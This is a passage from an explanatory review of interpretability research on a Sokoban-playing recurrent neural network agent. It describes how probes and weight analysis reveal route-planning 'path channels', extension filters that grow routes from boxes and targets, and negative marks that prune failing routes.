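| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The single-square probe on the raw board is a weak baseline, because one square contains almost no information about where a box will go. The 3×3 columns give a fairer comparison. Adding the neighbouring squares improves the raw-board probe a lot but the probe on the network's activations only a little, which suggests that the network stores each arrow at the square it belongs to.

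Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of moves, such as left, left, then up. Probes that read a whole layer at once, with 64 times as many weights, predicted the move n steps ahead only a little better than the same probes on the raw board. So the agent's plan is more like a map with arrows than a list of moves. If two planned paths cross, the arrows don't show which one comes first.

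Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of box arrows in the agent they trained. Their probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves up to 50 steps ahead.

### Fifteen extra ticks

Bush and colleagues then ran 1,000 episodes with five thinking steps at the start and read the plan after each of the fifteen ticks. The macro F1 rose over the ticks for both kinds of arrow and at all three layers. In pictures of single levels, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet. Several routes often lengthen in the same tick, and occasionally one replaces another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later analysis, examines the weights that produce this growth in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues released.

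Bush and colleagues found that the plan still grew when they removed the agent from the board, so that no move could affect anything. Arrows spread until they joined boxes to targets. In some of these levels the finished plan later faded, and they could not explain why.

Bush and colleagues checked the time course against behaviour on levels like the corridor above, with 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6, two at 10 and three at 14. Each thinking step is three ticks, so the agent needed about three more ticks for every four more squares. This shows that something travels down the corridor at a limited speed and changes the first move when it arrives. Bush and colleagues take the result as evidence of search, because a search backward from the far box would take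 longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor, but a flood-fill from the far box would also take longer.

The rising curve has other limits as evidence:

- It measures agreement with what the agent did later. An agent that was settling on a bad plan would produce a rising curve as well. The claim that the plans get better rests on the extra levels solved, and the curve adds only that the arrows change over the same ticks.
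- The probes learned from activations at the last tick of each move, taken from whole episodes in which most of the plan had long been in place. Some of the low score at the first ticks may mean that the early activations hold the plan in a form these probes read badly.
- A curve averaged over 1,000 episodes and 64 squares climbs smoothly whether routes lengthen, get replaced or merely become easier to read. Only the pictures of single levels distinguish these cases, and those levels were handmade for the purpose.

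Taufeeque and colleagues got a similar curve on hard levels, and found that the chains of arrows starting at boxes grow longer as well as more accurate. The box probe's score rose by 0.96 points per move while the agent paced in cycles, and by 0.60 per move at the same stage of other episodes. But plans scored 51 at the start of a cycle and 68 in the other episodes, and a worse plan has more room to improve, so pacing may not explain the whole difference.

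None of these curves shows the network comparing plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that it does. They found no place where the network holds two complete plans at once, and no probe that could read off how good each plan was. The benefit of thinking steps on a level also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine there. They concluded, with what they call low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The network might still compare plans in a way these probes miss.

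### Rewriting the arrows

If the arrows are a plan in the sense used here, changing them must change the moves. Bush and colleagues tested this on the short-route and long-route levels mentioned earlier. In 200 of them, the agent could walk to the boxes by either route, and in the other 200 it could push one box along either route. Each set came from reflecting and rotating 25 handmade levels. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To change this, they marked the short route "never" at every move. They also added an arrow on the long route's first square, pointing along that route, until the agent had followed it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

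| Layer edited | Walking route, probe vectors | Walking route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random figures for walking are averages over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. Some sets must therefore have caused the detour in most levels, so disturbing the squares on the short path can be enough to send the agent the other way, whatever the vector represents. The box result at layer 3 is clearer, at 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors, whose results varied by only about five points.

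Bush and colleagues also used the edits to improve the agent's play. On 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and most with them. When they added one arrow at the corridor entrance, pointing inwards, the agent solved many of these levels without thinking steps, at suitable edit strengths. The backward-growing route would have left the same arrow at that square after enough ticks. This is the most direct evidence that the extra ticks help because of the arrows.

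All these levels were handmade, and each offered a clean choice between two ways. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on hard levels from the standard set, changing one arrow at a time. Their edit moves the activations h just far enough that the probe's score for the wanted direction reaches a chosen level α, and does nothing if the score is already there:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

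where p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Over 24,000 cases, the box went the way the edit pointed 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a square as steerable if any of the three other directions worked without jamming the box at once. Arrows for the agent's own steps did far worse, at 7.1% and 20.7%.

So one group steered the agent's walking almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. Their labels differ a little, since Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to decode, but I suspect the levels matter more.

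In an ordinary level, the agent walks mostly to get into position to push boxes, so a changed footstep conflicts with the box arrows that the edit left in place. In the handmade walking levels, no box arrow favoured either path. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the agent return to a better plan soon after they stopped editing, which is consistent with the network recomputing its plan at every tick.

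### Arrows and extra time during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies with more readable arrows gained more levels from the extra steps. The copies whose arrows improved most between the first and fifteenth ticks also gained the most levels.

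This is what we would expect if the extra ticks work through the arrows, but it is a correlation within a single training run, where almost every ability improves at once. The probe scores could also rise because the agent becomes more predictable, since their labels are its future moves and a half-trained agent wanders about. The benefit from extra time also doesn't keep growing with skill. In the longer run by Taufeeque and colleagues, it slowly declined on medium levels. The edited corridor levels are better evidence that the extra ticks work through the arrows.

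### The same arrows in other designs

DRC(3,3) reuses its weights at every tick, which makes it easy to learn a repeated operation that lengthens the route. Bush and colleagues trained three other networks to see whether the arrows depend on this reuse.

DRC(1,9) has one layer and nine ticks per move. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels after 100 million moves, and five thinking steps added only 0.8% on medium levels. Its arrows were still readable, and they grew more accurate over the 45 extra ticks. DRC(9,1) has nine layers and one tick per move. It solved 94.2%, and thinking steps added 5.3%. Box arrows were clearly readable only at layers 6 to 8 and agent arrows only at layers 8 and 9, so the plan forms in the later layers. This plan also improved over the thinking steps. Steering a box worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes read layer 8 slightly better, so the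 layer where the plan is easiest to read is not always the one where an edit takes effect.

The ResNet is the strictest test because it has no memory. It passes the board once through 24 blocks, each with its own weights, and each block adds its result to what it received. Its probe scores rose until about block 10 for box arrows and about block 16 for agent arrows, then fell. In four levels that Bush and colleagues show, routes extend over the first ten blocks, and in two of those levels the plan is complete by the tenth. So the plan does improve across layers even when no weights repeat. Planning the boxes' routes first and fitting the agent's walk around them also makes sense for Sokoban.

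Some of this rise is inevitable, since information crosses only a few squares per block. Oddly, the steering edits worked very well at the first block, where the arrows are still poor. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts its plan there and refines it later. But the edits may work there simply because they affect all the later blocks, much as a change to the board would, in which case their success is weak evidence of where the plan is.

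In DRC(3,3), by contrast, the layers differ little, and most of the improvement comes with ticks.

### AI agents repeat the investigation

In October 2026, Du and Chung used the Sokoban work to test AI agents as researchers (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). They gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The agents worked in a shared environment named Station, without access to the web or to the results of Bush and colleagues, one of whom was Chung. An automatic grader then checked the agents' reports against eleven findings of the original paper, counting a finding only if the report stated it and gave evidence. One of the original authors agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

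Over three runs, the teams recovered 8.33 of the eleven findings on average. They did best at decoding future moves from the network's activations and less well at describing how plans form and at steering. They never recovered the finding that routes grow from both ends. The models behind the agents date from 2026, so the original paper may have been in their training data. But memory alone cannot explain the score, because other research systems built on the same models recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings.

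The eleven findings include the plan's improvement from tick to tick. Du and Chung report scores for groups of findings rather than individually, so their result supports the decoding work more firmly than it does the tick-by-tick improvement.

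## The Sokoban agent: how its weights lengthen a route

A probe combines many activations into one reading, so the arrows from the probes do not show which activations hold the plan or which weights extend it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, looked for both in the DRC(3,3) agent from the earlier study of pacing. They presented the work at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the agent stores its routes in particular parts of the hidden state, which a person can label by looking at them, and that small filters in the weights copy a route onward one square at a time.

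### Path channels

Each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. One of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map called a channel, so the agent has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by eye. In 20 channels, a strong value on a square means that the agent will later push a box from that square in one particular direction. For example, if a box has to travel four squares to the right, a box-right channel shows a row of four strong values. Ten more channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are called the path channels. Some of them use strongly negative values as marks, and many store their marks a square or two away from the square they refer to, but neither difference affects how the method works.

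The other 37 channels hold mostly short-lived information. Eight of them mainly mark where the targets are, eight hold the next move, and 21 are unlabeled because nobody could tell what they do.

The channels partly show which of two crossing routes comes first, which the probes' arrows could not. Some channels are accurate for about the next ten moves, others for roughly ten to fifty moves ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down. The "down" mark stays in a long-term channel because the "right" mark keeps the short-term "down" channel switched off at that square. After the first box passes, the "right" mark disappears and the "down" mark moves into the short-term channel.

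To check channel labels assigned by eye, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from simple facts. Predictions based only on the current positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor had an average correlation of 0.21 with the box channels and 0.13 with the agent channels. Adding the moves that the agent went on to make raised these averages to 0.66 and 0.51, which still leaves much of the agent channels' activity unexplained.

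They then tested whether the plan depends on these channels. At each move they replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network would have computed had it started from a blank hidden state one move earlier. The channels could still do short calculations, but they lost whatever had built up over previous moves. On medium levels, doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also tested 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The difference therefore comes mostly from what the channels hold, and much less from their number. The agent still solved some levels with all 59 disrupted, presumably because nine layers of computation per move are enough to rebuild a short plan from scratch.

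Editing the channels also changes what the agent does. In 10,000 recorded moves, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels to signal a different action and counted how often the agent took it.

| What the experimenters edited | Agent took the new action |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
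| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, earlier study | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, earlier study | 20.7% |

The channel scores count a success if any of the other directions worked, so they are shown beside the earlier study's more generous probe figures, which follow the same rule. For boxes, the channels score only slightly better than the probe, which was tested on harder levels. The channels are clearly better for the agent's own steps, but they still score only 53.2%, partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent is walking without a box, and the test also included moves with a box.

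### Starting at both ends

The network's first stage turns the picture of the board into activations. Together with the weights that follow, it amounts to one 9×9-square filter per channel, which reacts to objects up to four squares away. In a box-right channel, a box produces activations on the squares to its right, and a target produces them on the squares to its left, because a box arriving from the left must move right through those squares. A route therefore starts as two short segments, one leading away from the box and one leading back from the target. On small boards these segments can cover much of the distance. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues show, two complete routes from a box to a target are already visible at the second tick.

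Filters of 3×3 squares then lengthen the stubs. Straight-extension filters connect the channels for one direction to each other. One version extends the route forward from the box, and another extends it backward from the target. Turning filters connect the channels for two directions, so that a route going down can continue to the right. The straight filters have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route keeps going in one direction for as long as it can. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the order as straight lines first, with turns added near walls or where the line meets squares on a perpendicular route.

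This small example uses one filter with invented weights, whereas the real network has several filters acting at once. A box is on square A and its target is square T, with open floor between them.

```
A(box)   B   C   D   T(target)
```

The right-going route needs marks on A, B, C and D, since the box has to leave each of these squares to the right. The forward filter is

```
0     0     0
0.4   0.5   0
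0     0     0
```

To update a square, the network centres this grid on it, multiplies each weight by the old value underneath, and adds up the nine products. The weight of 0.4 adds 0.4 times the left-hand neighbour's value, and the weight of 0.5 keeps half of the square's own value. At the start only A has a mark, with value 1. For B, the sum is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, so B gains a mark. For C, the sum is 0 because B and C both started at 0. The route has grown by one square. If the picture of the box keeps A at 1 throughout, the next rounds are as follows.

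| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| After many | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The backward filter is the mirror image, with 0.4 on the right. If D already has a mark from the target, B and C both receive marks in the first round, which completes the route. The forward filter alone needs three rounds to reach D.

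Without a stop signal, the forward filter would go on to mark T and the squares beyond it. The picture of the board and the channels that mark targets provide this signal by adding a negative amount to the path channels at the target. If that amount is −0.5 in the example, it outweighs the 0.2 or so that arrives from D, and the value at T stays below zero. Taufeeque and colleagues show the same effect in one of the real box-right channels, where the extension filters add positive values at the squares of the box and the target, and negative contributions cancel them. Walls also produce negative values, which stop a route and can travel back along it and erase it.

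The network then turns the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand directly above it, and one filter copies the box-down marks into an agent-down channel one square higher. The agent channels also have their own straight-extension filters, which fill in the agent's path to the box. Next-action channels pick out the mark at the agent's square, and a maximum over the whole board passes it to the network's last stage, which outputs the move. After the move, the new picture produces values of the opposite sign at the new positions of the agent and the box. These values delete the part of the route the agent has just used, while the plan may still be growing elsewhere.

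### One square per convolution

A mark can move at most one square per convolution because the filters are 3×3. The whole-board summaries cannot speed it up, because they give every square the same number.

The layers run one after another within a tick, so a route can gain a square in every layer that has a channel for its direction. If a direction had channels in only one layer, its route could grow by one square per tick, or three per move. Taufeeque and colleagues think the faster growth from using several layers is one reason the network keeps several channels for the same direction. In their list, box-right has two channels in each of the three layers, so a route to the right could gain three squares per tick and nine per move. Box-down has channels only in the first two layers, and box-up only in the first and third, so these routes may be limited to two squares per tick unless the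 channels that combine directions help extend them.

On a 20×20 board, according to the paper's text, marks had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. The figure caption gives a much earlier time, the first tick of the second move, which is the fourth tick overall. The caption's time is possible because four ticks contain twelve convolutions and the first stage provides a head start of a few squares. "Steps" in the text is probably a slip for "ticks".

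On average, the plan grows far more slowly than the nine squares per move that the layers would allow. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the box plan gained 1.37 squares per move in ordinary play and 2.03 while the agent paced. These averages include moves at which most routes were already complete, so they do not measure top speed. The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues are a better guide, and they suggest a top speed of about four squares per move, less than half that limit.

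If the speed limit matters, an agent with fewer layers should begin with a shorter plan and catch up later. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, which studied Sokoban agents of a related design that make one pass through their layers per move. They compared a two-layer agent with a four-layer one that used about the same amount of computation per move. They used the kind of probe that Bush and colleagues introduced to measure what share of each agent's future steps could already be read from its activations. The four-layer agent started with the higher share, and the two-layer agent drew level over the next few moves. The two played almost equally well. When Anokhin and colleagues removed the state that the agents carry from move to move, adding layers kept helping, up to sixteen at the largest budget. Layers and moves seem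 to be interchangeable ways of adding rounds of convolution. But the two-layer and four-layer agents also differed in how much they computed in parallel in each layer, so depth may not explain the whole initial gap.

### Short routes win without a stored length

The agent usually takes the shortest route because routes grow at about the same rate, and the shortest is normally the first to connect a box with its target. Directions compete at each square, and once a route has connected, its marks strengthen and suppress those of competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of the marks does not reflect a route's length, even though the agent loses points for every move.

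Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes from box to target, one of 13 squares and the other of 7. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, stopping each two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, and the agent chose the longer one, which had arrived with stronger marks because straight-extension filters had carried it over the last stretch. When they stopped the long route three squares short and the short one two, the agent chose the short one.

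This was a single level with an artificial starting state, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent takes a detour in ordinary play. It does rule out value iteration as an account of what the network computes, because value iteration started from the same faulty state would overwrite the marks with correct distances and settle on the route of 7 squares. The Sokoban network settles on whichever route connects first, or on the one with stronger marks if two connect at the same time. The straight filters are stronger than the turning ones, so a route with few bends should have an advantage in such ties, whatever its length.

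### Larger boards

The agent trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer wall. Its filters can run on a board of any size, but its last stage expects a fixed number of inputs. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage, which has about 800,000 weights, with a small read-out that takes the next move from the top layer. The read-out has 135 weights, according to a later description. On medium levels of the usual size, it picked the same move as the original stage 77.9% of the time.

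With this read-out, the agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted on the original board and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The larger levels came from collections made for human players, and many have more than four boxes, so these figures reflect several kinds of difficulty.

Zig-zag levels isolate the effect of distance. Each is a single winding alley that can be lengthened by adding more and longer turns. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how many thinking steps it received. Extra steps would have helped if the agent only needed more time to extend its route, so something other than time limits the route's length.

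On larger boards the marks weaken with distance until the route stops extending, 10 to 15 squares out. The settled values of the invented filter above also fall with distance, by a fifth at each square (1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51), reaching about 0.11 after ten squares and 0.04 after fifteen. More rounds do not help, because the marks have already settled at these values. Boxes and targets were never far apart on the training boards, so weights of this strength were good enough.

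If weak filters cause the fading, stronger ones should reduce it. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights, which update and maintain the hidden state, by a constant and changed nothing else.

| Level | Original weights | Weights × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | solved up to 15×15 | solved up to 25×25 |
| Level with a dead end on the way | solved at 20×20, failed at 30×30 and 40×40 | solved up to 40×40 |

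In the invented filter, multiplying by 1.2 turns the weights into 0.48 and 0.6. Each settled value would then be 1.2 times the one before it, since 0.48 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.2. The network also squashes its values into the range from −1 to 1 so, with tanh as the squashing function, the marks level off at about 0.46 however long the route becomes.

Scaling works less well in the real network, where marks still fade on much larger boards. Stronger scaling causes a different failure. On the 40×40 version of the dead-end level, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The network could not switch to another route, and the values on other squares changed erratically from move to move. This is plausibly because the same weights carry the signals that extend, stop and erase routes, so a factor that stops good routes from fading also preserves bad ones.

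Taufeeque and colleagues also tried scaling all the network's weights, and scaling only the filters of the path channels. Neither worked as well as scaling all the recurrent weights. The second result fits their account slightly awkwardly, because if the path channels' filters lengthen the route, strengthening only those filters ought to be enough. It may fail because the other channels supply the stop signals, which would then be too weak, but the experiment does not settle this.

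### What the account leaves open

The filters described here belong to one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident, but cannot prove, that any DRC(3,3) trained by reward on Sokoban learns the same method. They point out that three groups trained such networks independently, and that all three networks play about equally well and benefit from extra time. However, networks could behave alike while using different filters. Bush and colleagues provide evidence closer to the mechanism, since they saw routes grow from both ends in an agent they had trained themselves. This analysis does not address whether a network without repeated weights, such as the ResNet, lengthens its routes with similar filters.

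The clean patterns for straight extension and for turning are also averages over many filters. Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the filters between individual box-down channels, and most did not show the ideal pattern. The averages may still describe the combined effect correctly, because the contributions of several filters add up at each square, but a filter's labels alone are not enough to predict what it does.

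Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the mechanism above does not account for when the agent switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it forms, even when the best plan stays the same. The 21 unlabelled channels contribute to play on harder levels, but nobody has worked out how.

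Routes tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every open direction, as long as the box and the target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. A flood-fill from the target would reach every open square at the same distance in the same round. The extension filters cannot aim routes by themselves, because they apply the same weights at every square and use only the neighbouring marks. The network therefore appears to have some means of aiming its routes that Taufeeque and colleagues have not identified.

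## The Sokoban agent: how it drops a failing route

Routes that grow one square at a time from boxes and targets can run into a wall, pass through a corridor where the agent has no room to push, or end at a target that another box needs. In the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded, such routes often vanish within a few ticks and others replace them, sometimes before the agent has made its first move.

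The evidence for this is a set of pictures. For each kind of situation, Bush and colleagues built five levels by hand to make the plan easy to see, and plotted the box arrows that their single-square probe read from one layer. Some series show the plan after each of the first six ticks, and others after each of the first six moves. The researchers examined the pictures by eye, so the series show that such changes happen, but not how often in ordinary play.

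### A short corridor and a longer way round

In one level, a corridor leads from the upper-left box down and then right to the central target. After the first tick, the arrows take the box through this corridor. This is the shortest route, but it cannot work because the agent must stand on the box's left to push it right, and a box inside the corridor would block the agent's way to that side. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, these arrows disappear and the probe reads a longer route that avoids the corridor.

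The other four levels also have a short route that fails because the agent can't make one of the pushes. In one, the arrows take a box up a corridor although the agent can't get below it, and in another they take a box down although the agent can't get above it. In the fastest switch, the short route is in place after the first tick and the longer one after the second. In all five levels, a procedure that only joined boxes to targets over open floor would have kept the short route.

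Bush and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and their captions describe the agent as realising that a route is infeasible. The pictures support only the narrower claim that routes that would fail appear and then disappear. They don't show what removes them.

### Two boxes, one target

In another set of levels, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target. One series shows the change tick by tick:

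- **Ticks 1 to 3.** The probe reads a route from the upper-left box to the leftmost target, and a route from the lower-left box to the same target.
- **Ticks 4 and 5.** The lower-left box's route changes and now leads to a target at the top of the board. The upper-left box keeps its route.

The upper-left box can reach only the leftmost target, so the level becomes unsolvable if the other box takes it. The network therefore moved the correct box. In a second level, where only one of the two boxes could be moved elsewhere, the network again moved the correct one, and the change took a single tick. Two levels are a small sample, but the speed is plausible because three ticks contain nine convolutions, enough for a signal to cross an 8-by-8 board.

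The agent's own path can change in a similar way. In the corridor levels from the thinking-step experiments, the early arrows send the agent straight at the box beside the entrance, a mistake that blocks the corridor. During the thinking steps, a path for the agent grows backward from the far box. When it reaches the entrance, the agent's arrows near the entrance box change, and the new plan pushes that box out of the way. Bush and colleagues show five such levels with corridors 14 squares long. The agent solved all five with five thinking steps and none without them.

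### Walls that appear or vanish

In five levels, Bush and colleagues also added a wall after the agent's first move, on a square that a box's planned route crossed. In all five, the agent's plan changed over the following moves to a route around the wall. In one level, the agent had planned to push the central box straight down, and the new route went right, down, left and then up to the same target.

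They then did the reverse and removed a wall in the middle of an episode, which opened a shorter route.

| Wall removed after | Did the plan switch to the shorter route? |
|---|---|
| Move 1 | Yes |
| Move 1 | Yes |
| Move 2 | Yes |
| Move 2 | No |
| Move 3 | No |

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives. The table fits this idea, since a route has had more time to become complete when the wall disappears later, but five levels are too few to establish a trend. The difference between the two experiments is stronger evidence. The agent responded reliably when a new wall made its current route impossible, but not when removing a wall only made another route better.

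### How a negative mark erases a route

The weights of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed may explain why walls have this effect. The extension filters, which lengthen a route by copying its marks to neighbouring squares, copy negative values as well as positive ones. If a route has grown backward from a target and its far end turns negative, the forward filter carries the negative value back along the route towards the target.

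The negative value arises inside the recurrent unit. Each mark h is a product,

h = o · tanh(c)

where c is the value stored in memory and o is an output gate, a number between −1 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every tick. As a route extends onto a square, c rises there. On wall squares, however, o becomes strongly negative, so the product is a negative mark.

A small example with invented weights shows how the retreat works. A route has reached a junction J and entered a blind branch.

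```
J   K   L   wall
```

In each round, the new mark on J, K or L is the average of its old mark and the old mark of the next square towards the wall. The wall's mark stays at −1. A second direction out of J competes with the first, and its mark is 0.5 minus half of J's old mark in the first direction.

| Round | J, first direction | K | L | J, rival direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
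| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.63 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.39 | −0.24 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.53 | −0.91 | 0.31 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −0.72 | −0.95 | 0.46 |

L turns negative in round 1, and the negative value takes two more rounds to reach each further square, so the agent takes longer to give up a longer blind branch. In round 4 the rival direction becomes stronger, because the mark that suppressed it has faded. The example leaves out the filter that keeps renewing the branch from J. Including that filter would slow the retreat.

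### Three decision points on a 20×20 board

Taufeeque and colleagues followed a real retreat on a 20×20 level and named three squares on it D1, D2 and D3. The times below come from the picture labels in their conference slides.

1. By the fourth tick, one route is growing forward from the box and another backward from the target.
2. At D1, the route from the target can continue up the board or turn left. It grows backward, so going up adds marks to a box-down channel, because a box arriving from above moves down. Turning left adds marks to a box-right channel. The straight-extension filters are stronger than the turning ones, so the box-down marks win and the route continues up.
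3. At D2 the route meets a wall, turns, and continues in a box-right channel until it meets another wall at D3. This is the state at the 17th tick, during the sixth move.
4. The wall at D3 produces a strong negative mark. The forward filter carries it back towards D2, and the box-down marks at D1 weaken. Since the negative mark starts in a box-right channel, it presumably reaches the box-down marks through the turning filters.
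5. The box-right direction at D1 becomes active. The route grows that way and joins the one coming from the box. The correct plan is in place by the 29th tick.

The retreat and the new route together took at most twelve ticks, or four moves. This is backtracking, although the network never stores D1 as a place to return to. The negative mark travels back along the route, and the alternative at D1 grows once the marks there have weakened enough.

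### Forcing the wall's mark positive

If the negative mark causes the retreat, removing it should leave the bad route in place. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the values on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, which turned the negative marks positive. The network no longer retreated and instead tried to join the two routes straight through the wall.

They then ran a broader test on 512 levels. They looked for moves at which a mark on a route lost more than half its strength just after the value of a neighbouring square in the same path channel had turned negative. In these cases they forced the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the mark no longer fell.

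| Channels | Mark no longer fell |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% (± 5.0) |
| Short-term | 48.9% (± 3.3) |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to negative values having other causes in short-term channels. A long-term channel holds pushes that are still far off, so a negative value there usually means that a route is being withdrawn. In a short-term channel, a negative value can also come from competition between directions, or from rules of thumb that keep the agent out of positions where a box is permanently stuck. Flipping the neighbour's sign does not prevent drops with these other causes. The researchers expect that filtering out those cases would raise the short-term score, but they have not done this.

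Flipping the sign removes the negative value and adds a positive one, which the extension filters carry to the mark under test. Some marks may therefore have survived because of the added positive value. Setting the neighbour to zero would separate the two effects. The D3 test has the same problem, because the experimenters put positive marks on the wall. Both tests still show that the sign of a mark next to a route can decide whether the route survives. The percentages cover only drops that followed a negative neighbour, so they don't give the share of all abandoned routes that end this way.

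### Competition between directions

A retreat helps only if another route can replace the failing one. At each square, the weights connecting the short-term path channels subtract each direction's mark from the marks for the others, and most directions also reinforce themselves. The strongest direction therefore grows and pushes the others towards zero. The long-term channels are not involved in this process.

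Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition on a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible by the second tick, with similar marks on the box's own square. By the sixth tick, "down" dominates on that square, and the other route fades over the next few ticks. The network settles on "down" because the box-down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the box-right channels. When they set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active and the network did not settle on either. This is a single level built to produce a tie, but it shows that the choice there depends on these connections.

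One of the steering experiments by Bush and colleagues is consistent with this. When they left out the "never" marks on the short route and added only the arrow on the long one, success fell sharply for the agent's walking path but much less for box routes. A stronger arrow on the box's square would suppress the short route's direction there, so the "never" marks would matter less. They drew the related conclusion that the agent's walking path depends more on squares to avoid than box routes do.

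The competition appeared early, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Most of the benefit from thinking steps also arose early, as expected if they help partly by letting the network replace bad routes. But so much changes at that stage of training that the timing is weak evidence of this.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four networks trained from other random starting points. All four have the straight-extension filters, and most show the same pattern of reinforcement and suppression. The mechanism is therefore more likely to be typical of DRC(3,3) and to operate in the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, although nobody has traced it there.

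### Routes that the network fails to drop

The network can fail to erase a bad route when its recurrent weights are too strong. On the dead-end level with D1 to D3, stronger recurrent weights helped the network plan at 40×40, but too large a factor left the plan stuck in a loop. This may be because stronger weights let a route sustain itself at high values, so a negative mark from one wall is too weak to overturn it.

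The two levels where the agent ignored a vanished wall may have a related cause. The old route was still possible, so no wall produced a negative mark along it. That route had already joined its box to its target, and connected routes suppress competing ones. A shorter route would have had to grow despite that suppression, which is harder the longer the first route has been in place. This would give a mechanism for Bush and colleagues' "completed route" conjecture.

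### Why target reassignment is harder to explain

The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes negative values at obstacles, which the extension filters carry back to prune a route. This explains the levels with added walls well, but the corridor levels less well, because the floor there is open and the problem is where the agent can stand. The first stage of the network covers up to four squares around each square, so it could place a negative mark where a wall blocks the square the agent would have to push from. It is harder to see how such a local rule could reject a push for cutting the agent off from a different box.

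Target reassignment is even harder to explain. The competition acts between directions on the same square, but two boxes can approach a target from different sides without their routes sharing a square. If the routes do share their last stretch, they point the same way there and should strengthen each other. Nothing in the known mechanism marks a target as taken by a planned push. The network also tends to keep whichever route connects first, so the first assignment should persist, but the pictures show it changing.

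The agent grows a route backward from every target, including targets that no box is heading for. In one of the five levels, the reassigned box joined a route that already led back from its new target. This explains where the new route comes from, but not why the agent drops the old one.

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network compares the agent's path with the box's route at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and changes the box's route at layer 3. They base this on their edits to the corridor levels. An arrow that sends the agent into the corridor worked very well at layer 2. An arrow that pushes the first box aside worked no better than random vectors at layer 2, but at layer 3 it worked much better than the agent's arrow. This conflict is between a walking path and a push, and the network might handle a conflict between two boxes differently. Repeating the sign-flipping and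 connection-cutting experiments on the levels with two boxes and one target would show whether reassignment depends on the same weights as the retreat from walls.

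## Transformers that find paths in trees, graphs and mazes

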